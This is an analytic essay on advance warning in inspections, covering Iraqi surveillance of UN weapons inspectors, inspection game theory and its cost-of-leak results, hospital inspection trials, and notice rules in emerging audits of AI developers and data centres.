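The most detailed evidence comes from the Iraq Survey Group, which questioned former officials and read captured files. Its final report, published in 2004, is usually called the Duelfer report after Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who led the group at the time.

According to the report, the Iraqi Intelligence Service was in charge of watching the inspectors. It wanted to identify spies among them and to predict which sites they would visit, so Iraq could clean those sites first. Its officers bugged hotel rooms, listened to telephone calls and travelled with every inspection convoy. Some carried equipment in their cars to intercept the inspectors' radio messages.

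The service also tried to recruit inspectors. Saddam's former secretary said a presidential decree in the mid-to-late 1990s ordered it to approach them, especially the Americans, and offer them favourable business deals with Iraq once they had left the UN. A former officer of the Special Security Organization said it had recruited sources on inspection teams to learn about planned visits.

The Special Security Organization handled last-minute warnings. One of its officers travelled with the inspectors, and when he learned their destination he alerted the site by walkie-talkie, using a prearranged code. A colleague at the site could then use any means necessary to keep the inspectors out until staff had finished cleaning up.

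The radio warning therefore added to the time staff gained from the delay at the gate. For example, if the travelling officer worked out the destination 20 minutes before the convoy arrived, and his colleague kept the inspectors waiting for 50 minutes, as long as the wait in Baghdad on 17 September 1997, the staff would have 70 minutes. If they needed an hour to burn a box of records, neither the warning nor the delay alone would have given them enough time.

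Duelfer and Richard Spertzel, an UNSCOM biologist, told Silverman (2002), in *Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics*, that Iraq also kept profiles of inspectors' expertise and followed their travel long before they arrived. A team of mostly microbiologists would probably not be looking for missile engines, so Iraq could use a team's membership to narrow down the sites it was likely to visit. Spertzel recalled that a new member of his team had moved between Salt Lake City and Minneapolis only days before travelling to Iraq, and that an Iraqi official asked her how far apart the two cities were.

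The interviews are better evidence than a clean building because the officers were describing their own work, and their accounts match much of what inspectors had suspected. But some of the officers were in American custody and may have exaggerated their service's skill or told interrogators what the interrogators wanted to hear. The report does not estimate how many inspections Iraq knew about beforehand.

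Iraq clearly did not know all of the inspectors' targets in advance. In September 1997, Diane Seaman caught two men on the back stairs of a food laboratory with briefcases full of Special Security Organization papers. They would hardly have been there with the papers if they had expected her. Even when Iraq had warning, it did not always manage to hide documents. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi agency that dealt with UNSCOM, told investigators that inspectors found the Air Force document in July 1998 because a brigadier had been too lazy to hide it while they waited outside. According to Amin, a court sentenced the brigadier to between five and ten years in prison.

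### How UNSCOM protected its plans

UNSCOM was slow to respond to Iraqi spying. Many of its staff had worked in the military or intelligence, but they had joined an organisation used to sharing information freely. They eventually took precautions, which Tucker describes as modest. UNSCOM set up secure areas in its New York and Baghdad offices, restricted the circulation of inspection reports, and gave inspectors radio call-signs so eavesdroppers would not know who was talking.

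Restricting who knew the plan reduced the chance that Iraq would learn the target days ahead. Roundabout routes gave the Iraqi escorts less time to radio a warning. If a warning got through, helicopters over the site could still spot anyone driving equipment away.

UNSCOM could not get rid of its Iraqi escorts, who could delay a convoy without knowing where it was going. Spertzel said they sometimes failed to turn up, so a team due to leave at 7:30 set off at 9:30. Other Iraqi vehicles sometimes split up a convoy on the road.

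Inspectors usually flew into Iraq on two days' notice, so Iraq knew when to expect a new round of visits. In 1992 UNSCOM began moving inspectors to Baghdad semi-permanently and making unannounced helicopter flights to suspected sites. The Washington Post reported that American officials wanted about 20 inspectors there, enough to cover the few areas with the industry for a major missile or nuclear programme. They hoped that constant visits would force Iraq to move hidden equipment, which aircraft could then detect. But Tucker thought that covering all of Iraq's possible hiding places so intensively would take far more people and money than the UN had.

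### Inspecting the concealment system

Iraq had spent four years moving the documents that it handed over in August 1995. In 1991 Kamel had ordered weapons factories to give their most important technical papers to the security services. Guards hid some in houses in Baghdad. They also put nuclear papers in a railway carriage and shuttled it between Baghdad and Haditha, in western Iraq.

When Kamel fled, guards drove the papers to a farm west of the capital and began burning them. After nearly two days they had destroyed about a quarter of them. Then somebody decided to blame Kamel for the whole concealment effort, and the guards took the rest to his chicken farm for the UN to find. Inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as if someone had thrown dirt over them to make them look long abandoned.

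At that rate, the guards would have needed about eight days to burn the whole collection. But the archive had no fixed location, so inspectors could raid every building on their list and still miss it if the guards moved it first.

From 1996, UNSCOM therefore tried to find the people who were moving things, in an effort led by Scott Ritter. An inspection could be useful even if the building was empty, because it might prompt the guards to warn each other or move something elsewhere. Inspectors could learn from these reactions by watching from the air and listening to the radio traffic. UNSCOM made its radio recordings for this purpose, with American, British and Israeli help.

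These searches made Iraq more suspicious of the inspectors' motives. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter based largely on captured Iraqi records, cites a later CIA study, according to which Iraqi officials took the new searches as proof that weapons were a pretext for removing their government.

### American spying through UNSCOM

UNSCOM relied on governments for much of its intelligence, and Israel was a particularly sensitive partner. Ekéus (2023) devotes a chapter of his memoir, *Iraq Disarmed*, to working with Israel. Iraqi eavesdroppers had discovered the cooperation by early 1998.

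In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM to plant spying devices in Iraq. Officials acknowledged that Washington had gathered intelligence through the inspectors. In March, further reports said American technicians had hidden antennas in equipment that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's remote cameras. They used the antennas to intercept Iraqi military communications without telling UNSCOM.

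UNSCOM had agreed to accept help from foreign intelligence services in looking for hidden weapons, but not to let one of them use its cameras as cover for collecting military secrets. When the reports appeared, the inspectors had already left Iraq, just before four days of American and British bombing in December 1998. Iraq's vice president, Taha Yassin Ramadan, had called UNSCOM a "commission of spies" and said its work was over, and the reports made the spying charge much harder to dismiss.

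A state has a good reason to watch inspection teams that include foreign spies, but it can also use that surveillance to learn which building to clear of evidence before the inspectors arrive. The Iraqi Intelligence Service was using it for both purposes.

### Washington's objections to surprise visits

UNSCOM's secrecy also depended on its supporters. In June 1998 it began planning raids on two sites where it expected to find evidence of banned weapons. According to *U.S. Fought Surprise Inspections* (Gellman, 1998), UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, hid the plans from most of his staff but sent aides to brief the American and British governments. He was supposed to treat all Security Council members equally and did not normally give them advance plans. An official told Gellman that it would have been "suicide" to go ahead without informing the two governments.

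Both governments told Butler's aides that the decision was UNSCOM's and then tried to talk him out of the raids. On 15 July a British official flew to New York to tell him that the time was not right. An American diplomat followed with a long list of concerns, and Butler cancelled the raids.

Butler rescheduled the inspections for 6 August. On 4 August Madeleine Albright, the US Secretary of State, telephoned him and argued that going ahead would be a big mistake because the Security Council was not ready to support him. Butler agreed to wait until 9 August. After another call from a senior American official on 7 August, he sent the team home.

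Gellman's sources were officials who objected to the American pressure. The White House denied trying to stop inspections. Albright said she had never told Butler how to do his job, and Butler said no Council member had given him instructions, but all three statements could be true even if he had received strong advice.

The United States had threatened Iraq with severe consequences if it blocked inspectors again. If Iraq had refused a surprise inspection, Washington would have had to carry out the threat or back down. So UNSCOM could keep a target secret from Iraq and still be unable to inspect it, because its main supporters did not want the crisis that might follow. Ritter resigned later that month. He said in a talk at the Washington Institute that American policy had made it impossible to go on disarming Iraq with honour.

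### Were the weapons already gone?

In July 1991, after unexpectedly thorough inspections, Saddam ordered Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq did not document the destruction, so it could not later prove what had happened to the weapons. Inspectors who found an empty bunker could not tell whether Iraq had moved its contents the day before or destroyed them years earlier.

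Suppose a government thinks Iraq is as likely to have hidden weapons as to have none. If Iraq has weapons, each inspection has a 30 percent chance of going to a site that holds some. Inspectors carry out ten inspections and find nothing. How much this should lower the government's estimate of the chance that Iraq has weapons depends on how often it thinks Iraq clears such a site before the inspectors arrive.

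| How often Iraq clears the site in time | Chance of ten empty inspections if Iraq has weapons | Chance that Iraq has weapons after ten empty inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 3% | 3% |
| Half the time | 20% | 16% |
| 80% of the time | 54% | 35% |
| Always | 100% | 50% |

Ten inspections that find nothing are strong evidence that Iraq has no weapons if it never gets a warning, but they are no evidence if it always gets one. Iraq's spying therefore hurt its own case by giving other governments a reason to discount every search that found nothing.

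After the invasion of March 2003, investigators could search without an Iraqi government to warn the sites. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Saddam had stocks of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons in 2003, though it could not rule out that Iraq had a few weapons of no military significance. Between 2004 and 2011, American forces recovered almost 5,000 chemical munitions left over from the 1980s. Several senior Iraqi officers told investigators that Saddam would have used such weapons against the invasion if he had had them.

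According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA's later study concluded that Iraq's major concealment operations had ended in 1995. Tip-offs are therefore a poor explanation for why inspectors found no hidden weapons stocks from 1996 to 1998. They better explain the missing papers, and some of the empty sites in earlier years, when Iraq was still hiding an archive and nuclear materials.

### What Iraq was hiding instead

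Before an inspection of one of its sites, the Special Security Organization told its officers to hide Saddam's orders, war plans, staff lists and anything about his family. They also hid papers on prisoners and human rights abuses. Officers took the material home and brought it back after the inspectors left. Factory managers hid records of conventional weapons and equipment that Iraq had illegally bought from firms in Russia, Belarus and Yugoslavia.

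Saddam also feared that inspectors could pinpoint his location for American bombers. In late 1998 he refused to let them into a Ba'ath Party headquarters for this reason, according to a former official. To the inspectors, all of this would have looked the same as hiding a weapons programme.

Other secrets concerned past weapons. Amin said that Iraq would not hand over the Air Force document because it recorded the use of chemical weapons against Iran, and Iran might have used it to claim compensation. After inspectors found it, Saddam set up a committee to remove records of old weapons programmes from military factories. Removing them made inspectors less likely to find another embarrassing paper, but it also destroyed evidence that might have helped to account for the missing weapons.

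Iraq went even further at Rashdiya, its former centrifuge laboratory. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the centrifuge programme, recalled stripping the laboratory to its frame, removing the topsoil and building an exact replica with no detectable traces of enriched uranium. At first he thought Saddam wanted to protect the programme in order to restart it. By 1993 Obeidi had concluded that the deception was mostly a reaction to foreign pressure, because the inspectors had already dismantled the machinery for making a bomb.

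Former aides told the Iraq Survey Group that Saddam hoped to resume weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and that he had instructed scientists to keep the knowledge in their heads. These accounts suggest that the inspectors were right to distrust his intentions, though they misjudged what he still had.

### The cheater's dilemma

Iraq had a strong reason to prove that its weapons were gone, because it could not otherwise expect the UN to lift sanctions. In *Cheater's Dilemma*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq was trapped by its earlier lies. Admitting more about its past programmes would confirm that it had deceived the inspectors and make other governments less willing to lift sanctions, but the sanctions would also stay if it kept denying them.

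According to Braut-Hegghammer's *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), an Oxford lecture on her research, in 1991 Iraqi scientists recommended admitting everything at once, because inspectors were bound to find such large programmes. Kamel instead decided to declare only what he thought foreigners already knew. In October 1991 the CIA judged that Iraq was hiding things mainly to keep its options open, and less because it feared revealing what it had done. Braut-Hegghammer thinks this judgement was sensible at the time, but says that analysts never seriously revisited it as Iraq began to disclose more.

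In 1995, Iraq handed over the chicken farm papers, which the CIA later called a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face. But the papers revealed weapons work that inspectors had not suspected, which convinced them that Iraq was good at hiding things and was probably hiding more.

Braut-Hegghammer also found that Saddam had less control over his officials than outsiders assumed. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to cooperate and insisting that the orders were genuine. Some officials still hid centrifuge designs and other papers in their gardens, hoping to profit from them or waiting for the government to fall. Others did not believe Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons. Someone whom inspectors caught hiding a document could therefore have been disobeying orders rather than following a secret one from Baghdad.

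*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but objects that it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement. Iraq had little reason to confess if the United States would keep sanctions in place anyway. In March 1997, Albright said Washington did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. This objection is strongest for the years after 1996 and explains less about Kamel's decision in 1991, which he made before Iraq had tested whether honesty would be rewarded.

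### Claims of tip-offs in 2002 and 2003

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, the head of UNMOVIC, with stronger rights of access. By January 2003 the United States was accusing Iraq of repeating its old methods. A White House paper said that the Iraqi agency meant to help inspectors was tipping off sites, and that the Special Security Organization was tracking the inspectors' numbers, vehicles and direction of travel. It also said that thousands of Iraqi security personnel were working against about 200 inspectors.

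On 5 February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council satellite images of bunkers at Taji, a munitions depot north of Baghdad. Vehicles that analysts linked to chemical weapons appeared in the earlier image but were gone by the time inspectors arrived. Powell said this raised the suspicion that someone had tipped Iraq off.

Blix replied on 14 February. UNMOVIC had carried out more than 400 inspections without notice, and he told the Council that it had seen no convincing evidence in any of them that Iraq knew the inspectors were coming. He pointed out that Iraq had declared the depot and would have expected a visit. The images were also several weeks apart, so the movement could have been routine.

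The Iraq Survey Group later found some support for both sides. It cited information from a foreign government that Iraqi intelligence had contacted sites before UNMOVIC inspections and tried to learn future plans from sources inside the UN. Iraq also assigned as many as five escorts to each inspector. But former officials said Iraq's intelligence service had stopped bugging the inspectors and intercepting their radio messages for fear of being caught.

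Blix was careful to claim only a lack of convincing evidence that Iraq had warning of inspections. This did not prove that Iraq never had warning, because inspectors might not have noticed a discreet telephone call to a site. The White House had stronger grounds for saying that Iraq watched the inspectors than for treating this as a sign of hidden weapons.

An inspection on 16 January 2003 also suggests that any warning system had gaps. Inspectors found a large collection of documents about uranium enrichment at the home of the scientist Faleh Hassan. If Iraq had known about the visit and wanted to hide the papers, it could have moved them by car. The White House, however, presented the find as proof of concealment.

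By then, Saddam had told his commanders to let inspectors see everything, including Republican Guard battle plans. Units searched their own bases for old weapons that might embarrass him. The Special Security Organization still radioed ahead when inspectors approached a presidential site, but mainly so that Saddam could avoid them. He once left by the back gate as they arrived.

UNMOVIC had completed 731 inspections at 411 sites by the time the UN withdrew its staff on 18 March 2003, two days before the invasion. In autumn 2002, when his ministers worried about the inspections, Saddam had asked them, "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" One minister later said he had begun to wonder whether Saddam was hiding something from him too.

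## What theory and field trials say about the value of surprise

Iraq worked hard to learn where inspectors would go next. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions by rivals who must each guess what the other will do, can quantify the value of such knowledge. Outside arms control, researchers have tested whether inspectors find more on unannounced visits than on announced ones.

### Dresher's inspection game

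Melvin Dresher worked at RAND, an American research institute that advised the US government. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), he considered an inspector who can check only a fixed number of items or events, such as products on an assembly line or earth tremors that could be secret nuclear tests.

The game has *n* periods and *m* inspections. The host may violate the agreement once, in any period, or not at all. Inspectors catch the violation only if they inspect in the same period. They score +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the host complies throughout, and the host's score is the opposite of theirs. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, also assumes that the host knows how many inspections there will be and learns of each one as it happens. This fits New START, which had a fixed annual quota and hosts who escorted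 every team.

Suppose a treaty allows one inspection in two months. The table shows how the inspectors score, depending on what each side does in January.

| | Host violates in January | Host waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors come in January | +1: they catch it | −1: the host violates in February, when no inspection is left |
| Inspectors wait | −1: they miss it | 0: they come in February and the host complies |

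If inspectors always came in January, the host would always wait. If they never did, it would violate in January. They therefore have to choose at random. Call the chance that they come in January *p*. Their average score is then:

against a January violation: *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1

against waiting: −*p*

The two are equal when *p* is 1/3, and the inspectors then average −1/3 whatever the host does. Any other odds would let the host do better. With a coin toss, for example, the inspectors would average −1/2 against a host that waits.

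The host's best plan is also to violate in January with probability 1/3. When both sides play this way, inspectors catch a violation one time in nine and miss a violation four times in nine. The host complies the other four times. The average, 1/9 − 4/9, is again −1/3. Game theorists call this average the value of the game.

The inspectors come in January only a third of the time because an early visit uses up their only inspection, and the host can then cheat in February without being inspected. Saving the inspection deters the host from cheating in February.

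### The cost of a leak

Suppose a spy tells the host each of the inspectors' decisions in advance. The host then waits until February if an inspection is coming in January, and violates immediately if not. The inspectors score −1 every time, the same as if they had no inspections at all. The leak lowers their score by two-thirds of a point, and the spy only has to report the January decision.

A less reliable spy does proportionately less damage. If the spy's message gets through half the time, the inspectors average −1 in those cases and −1/3 in the others, or −2/3 overall. They can't improve on this by changing the odds of each choice, because a host that knows their decision can hold them to −1 whatever the odds.

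A host may also know less than Dresher assumed. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) solves a version of the game in which the host must fix its plan at the start and cannot react to a visit. Inspectors can then catch half of all violations by tossing a coin, which raises their average score to 0. Seeing past visits is therefore worth a third of a point to the host, and knowing about future visits another two-thirds.

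For any number of periods and inspections, with fewer inspections than periods, the value of Dresher's game is:

value = −C(*n* − 1, *m*) ÷ [C(*n*, 0) + C(*n*, 1) + … + C(*n*, *m*)]

Here C(*n*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose *m* things from *n*. With two periods and one inspection, the numerator is C(1, 1) = 1 and the denominator is C(2, 0) + C(2, 1) = 1 + 2 = 3, so the value is −1/3, as before. In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) proves a more general formula that includes this one.

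The table applies the formula to a year of 12 months and shows how the inspectors would score against a host that knew less or more.

| Inspections a year | Host fixes its plan at the start | Host sees each visit when it happens | Host knows every decision in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.83 | −0.85 | −1 |
| 3 | −0.50 | −0.55 | −1 |
| 6 | 0 | −0.18 | −1 |
| 9 | 0 | −0.01 | −1 |
| 11 | 0 | −0.0002 | −1 |

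Inspecting in eleven months of the year deters a host almost perfectly if it doesn't know which month will be without an inspection, but not at all if it does. Extra inspections therefore cannot make up for a reliable leak of the schedule unless they cover every period. Watching past visits helps the host much less than a leak does, and hardly at all when inspections are rare.

### Publishing the odds

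In Dresher's model, inspectors gain as much from catching a violation as they lose from missing one. The mathematician Michael Maschler thought this unrealistic, because a violation means the treaty has failed to deter, even if inspectors catch it. The inspectors could instead score −1/2 for a catch, −1 for a miss and 0 for compliance, while the host still scores −1 for a violation that is caught and +1 for one that is missed.

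If the inspectors keep their odds secret, they should still visit in January a third of the time. But they gain less from catching a violation, so the host can violate in January two-thirds of the time without making a January visit more attractive. The inspectors' average payoff falls to −2/3.

In *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, Maschler (1966) allowed the inspector to announce its chance of inspecting beforehand. If the inspector publicly commits to a one in three chance of coming in January, the host scores 1/3 on average whether it violates immediately or waits. If the inspector raises the chance to 34 percent, the host averages 0.34 by waiting and 0.32 by violating immediately, so it complies for as long as the inspector has an inspection left.

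| | Odds not announced | Odds announced |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors catch a violation | 22% | Never |
| Inspectors miss a violation | 56% | 33% |
| Host complies throughout | 22% | 67% |
| Inspectors' average score | −0.67 | −0.33 |

The announcement halves the inspectors' losses without changing how often they come in January, because it commits them to the announced odds. Without that commitment, inspectors who expected the host to wait would be tempted to skip January and save their inspection for February. The host would foresee this and violate in January. To be believed, inspectors need a way to prove that they follow the odds, and von Stengel suggests a roulette wheel or similar device. The host cannot reply with a threat of its own, because it has already promised to comply.

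An inspectorate could publish each site's chance of a visit, as long as it kept the result of each draw secret. A host that knows only the odds still faces a one in three chance of a visit if it violates in January. If it also knows the result of the draw, it faces no risk and the inspectors' payoff returns to −1. The IAEA's duty to announce the general periods of its inspections is riskier than publishing the odds, because an operator may infer when no inspectors will come.

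The inspectors must also carry out whatever the draw requires. UNSCOM called off surprise raids in 1998 under American and British pressure. A host that expects such cancellations will not believe the published odds.

### If inspectors can miss a violation

Dresher assumed that inspectors always recognise a violation when they visit. Avenhaus and Krieger also solve the game for inspectors who sometimes miss one. With Dresher's scores and one inspection in two months, their formulas give these results:

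| Chance of missing a violation during a visit | Average score, date secret | Average score, date leaked | Cost of the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.33 | −1 | 0.67 |
| 25% | −0.40 | −1 | 0.60 |
| 50% | −0.50 | −1 | 0.50 |
| 80% | −0.80 | −1 | 0.20 |

Keeping the inspection date secret helps most when inspectors are good at finding violations. If they miss more than half of the violations at the sites they visit, the host will violate even when it knows they are coming. Secrecy then matters less than improving the inspectors' instruments or access.

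The host in Dresher's game can only choose when to violate. A real host that gets more warning than it needs to clean up can also remove the evidence, which raises the chance that even a skilled team will miss the violation.

### If the evidence lasts

A violation in Dresher's game leaves no trace once the period ends. If evidence from January lasted until the end of February, inspectors could announce a visit for the last day of February and catch a violation in either month, so the host would gain nothing from a leak of the date. Most real evidence falls between these extremes, and the random-visit formula used for IAEA inspections can account for evidence that lasts any length of time.

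Inspectors may still want to find lasting evidence quickly. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes a plant that undergoes a thorough inspection at the end of each year, which always reveals any violation. The inspectors can make one extra visit during the year. The host wants a violation to go undetected for as long as possible.

Suppose the extra visit is also certain to reveal any violation already under way, with no false alarms. If the host can see the inspectors come and go, the best date is halfway through the year, and the inspectors need not keep it secret. A host that starts a violation on the first day has six months before they find it, and so does one that starts just after they leave. Random dates would not help, because the host can always wait until the visit is over.

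If the host cannot see the visit, perhaps because inspectors check a remote sensor, surprise helps. Inspectors do best by picking a random date in roughly the first 63 percent of the year, which cuts the average time to detection to about 4.4 months. But if a spy then reveals the date, the host can start cheating on the first day of the year when the visit is late, and just after the visit when it is early. The average then rises to about 8.1 months, which is worse than if inspectors openly came on 1 July every year.

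### False alarms and motives

*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats an inspection as an extension of a statistical test, so it can miss a violation or report one that didn't happen. False alarms embarrass the inspectors and anger the host. If inspectors were sure that the host was complying, they would prefer not to inspect, and the host could then cheat safely. Without a commitment from the inspectors, the host therefore cheats with at least a small probability.

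Announcing a strategy helps here too. Inspectors must decide how suspicious a reading has to be before they raise the alarm, and a lower threshold produces fewer misses but more false alarms. In Avenhaus's model, inspectors promise to inspect every time and announce a threshold just low enough that the host gains nothing by cheating. The host complies, and both sides accept occasional false alarms.

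To set the odds or the threshold correctly, inspectors need to know how much the host wants to cheat. If there are no false alarms, a host facing certain inspection complies only if the chance of detection exceeds:

gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss if caught)

If a government would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need a detection chance above 50 percent to deter it. If it values a secret bomb nine times as much as it fears exposure, they need more than 90 percent. No inspectorate can measure these values, and governments have a strong incentive to misrepresent them.

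Inspectors who misjudge the host's priorities can give a violation a better chance of success. Suppose the host in the two-month game values success ten times as much as it fears being caught. The inspectors should come in January 48 percent of the time. If they assume the host weighs the two equally and come in January only a third of the time, a January violation will succeed two times in three instead of about half the time.

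The best odds of inspecting in a given month also depend on small details of the rules. In Dresher's model, where the host may comply throughout, the inspectors should come in January a third of the time. If the host had to violate once, they should come in January half the time. Avenhaus warns that even people who have studied many such problems can hardly predict the answer to a new one.

More reassuringly, von Stengel shows that the best randomized inspection schedule is the same however many thefts of nuclear material a host plans, provided that the penalty for each is proportional to what the host would gain from it. Inspectors can therefore follow this schedule without knowing how many thefts have already succeeded.

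Arms control officials have complained that these models always treat a state as a possible cheat, even after it has ratified a treaty. Avenhaus replies that to show that inspections make compliance a state's best choice, one has to work out what the state would gain by cheating.

### Fare dodgers and hospitals

Public transport offers a rough test of the theory. Passengers gain nothing on average by dodging the fare once the chance of a ticket check, multiplied by the fine, equals the fare. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, that means checking one passenger in 20. Avenhaus calculates that fines should then cover the cost of the checks. Munich's rate of checking roughly matched the formula, but in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that ticket inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost.

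One reason, Avenhaus suggests, is that regular fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check any tickets, which would be the simplest kind of foreknowledge. But the inspectors also did not properly account for differences in how often and when passengers travel, and Avenhaus does not estimate how much money each problem cost.

Hospital inspections provide stronger evidence because researchers have directly compared announced and unannounced visits. Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben (2013) report in *Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* that politicians and regulators expected unannounced visits to give a clearer picture of risks and make regulation less burdensome. Critics of Denmark's announced visits, known as surveys, complained that inspectors saw an arranged version of reality.

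For *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys*, Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues (2017) invited every public hospital in Denmark to take part in a trial. Twenty-three (77 percent) agreed, including three university hospitals and five psychiatric ones. The researchers randomly assigned 12 to unannounced surveys and 11 to announced ones, and found no difference between the two groups in how much non-compliance with accreditation standards the surveyors detected.

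Random assignment makes it unlikely that the unannounced group contained better hospitals. But 23 hospitals are too few to rule out a moderate effect. Suppose surveyors had found a particular fault at six of the 12 unannounced hospitals and three of the 11 announced ones. If notice made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about a quarter of the time. The surveyors checked many standards at each hospital, which gives more data, but a badly run hospital probably fails several at once.

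The trial also could not show whether surprise improves hospitals between visits. *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals’ Patient Safety*, the plan for an Australian study, notes that the Danish researchers did not examine safety culture. If the possibility of a visit keeps staff careful all year, surveyors may find fewer faults, and counting faults alone would make surprise look useless.

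Other countries have adopted surprise hospital inspections anyway. The main American accreditation body introduced unannounced visits in 2006 because it considered them the "right thing to do". In 2017 Australia tried short-notice assessments, which typically give a hospital about 48 hours' notice, and it later made them compulsory for all hospitals.

### A hospital and a state that hides weapons

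The Danish result fits the theory if most of what the surveyors looked for would have taken longer to fix than the notice allowed. A manager who knows surveyors are coming can tidy a ward and update some files, but cannot quickly retrain the staff or change how doctors hand over patients. Similarly, a week's notice does little harm when arms inspectors check a large stock of declared plutonium.

The trial is a poor guide to how a state that hides weapons would behave. A hospital with a weak infection routine may not know about it, and has little reason to remove the evidence. Hospitals determined to deceive surveyors could also have declined to take part; 23 percent of those invited declined, for whatever reason. The surveyors were looking for common faults, whereas arms inspectors may be looking for one hidden object in a whole country, so notice could be decisive at one site even if it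 made no difference at 99 others.

Researchers cannot randomly assign governments to hide weapons. The closest arms control has come to such an experiment is the IAEA team's search for Iraq's uranium enrichment machines in June 1991, which failed when Iraq had a day's notice and succeeded when it had none. But the second time, the team also had American satellite intelligence, without which it could have gone to the wrong base, so surprise alone may not explain the success.

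## Notice in audits of AI developers and data centres

The uranium enrichment machines that Iraq moved on trucks in June 1991 were hard to hide because of their size. The evidence in an audit of an AI developer ranges from buildings that use as much electricity as a town to files that someone can delete in seconds, so a notice period that is harmless for one may be far too long for another. Developers train an AI model by running calculations on thousands of specialised chips in a data centre. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the file and enough chips can run the model.

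No treaty yet provides for inspections of data centres. A few governments have passed laws or set up voluntary schemes for checking AI developers, and most of these give the developer plenty of notice.

### Audits and evaluations in late 2026

In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI models, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check that it complies with the law, which includes following its own published safety plan.

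The audit clause has no rule on notice or unannounced visits. The developer chooses the auditor and signs the contract, so it will know, probably months ahead, who is coming, roughly when, and what they will check. It must show the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, but it may require auditors to read this on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

Long notice may do little harm to much of this audit. A developer with poor security or too few safety staff cannot fix that in a few weeks, just as a badly run Danish hospital could not quickly retrain its doctors. But the developer could write a risk assessment in November that it should have done in March, and backdate it.

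The European Commission's AI Office can evaluate general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Article 92 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires the office to consult a board of national representatives first. The office may then hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its testing and safeguards. A request for access must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline, which is the kind of information Iran worked to collect about the IAEA's plans.

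Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. It can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more if the evaluation needs it. The regulation sets no standard deadline. A developer can ask for more time, and the Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

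The AI Office has wider powers over products that a company builds on its own model. It may conduct "all necessary remote or on-site inspections" of these products, according to the European Parliament, and it has the powers of the national authorities that check whether goods on sale are safe. Under a 2019 EU regulation, those powers include unannounced on-site inspections. The EU therefore has a legal basis for some surprise visits. But the AI Office's new powers have applied only since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, so there is little record of how it uses them.

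The American arrangement depends on the developer coming forward. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order telling officials to design a voluntary framework for early government access to the most capable models, as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported. A developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other "trusted partners". *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft, quotes a clause saying the order does not authorise mandatory licensing. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), officials may also build on existing agreements under which developers let a government centre test models before release.

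Under this framework, the developer knows everything about the timing because it starts the process itself. Thirty days also gives the developer time to change the model after the government has tested it, so a good result is weak evidence about the released version unless someone checks that it matches the tested one.

### Proposals for treaty inspections

Researchers have proposed much faster inspections for international agreements that do not yet exist. The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025). The treaty would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI that could outthink humans at everything.

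Their draft requires countries to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a declared data centre. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips there, so notice would not matter. At suspected secret sites, they would use challenge inspections modelled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC).

| | CWC | Draft AI treaty |
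|---|---|---|
| Who can stop an inspection | 31 of 41 council members | Any council member |
| Can the accused vote? | No | Yes, if it is on the council |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after inspectors land | 24 hours after the council calls for the inspection |
| Checks on people leaving | None | Allowed |
| Annual limit for each country | None | 20 |

Despite the 24-hour limit, a host could have more than 24 hours' warning. The council's first two members, the United States and China, would both have to approve every inspection. China would therefore hear about a proposed inspection on its own territory during the council's discussion, and could either block it or use the time to remove evidence. The approval rule protects both powers from abusive requests, but it rules out surprise inspections of the two countries that lead in AI. A country that first asked for an explanation of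 a suspicious site would also have to allow five days for a reply, which would give the host at least 144 hours' warning.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes four levels of audit for AI companies. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks on one system and take most of what the company tells them on trust. They make short-notice and unannounced inspections only at the highest level, where they assume that the company may be trying to deceive them. The paper calls this level infeasible today but says it might be possible by late 2027 if large investments begin soon.

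*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more optimistic, rating surprise inspections of data centres as usable now, though labour-intensive. The two assessments are compatible because they cover different tasks. Inspectors can count chips without new technology, but they need reliable records to find out what those chips have been calculating, and most of the missing technology is for that second task.

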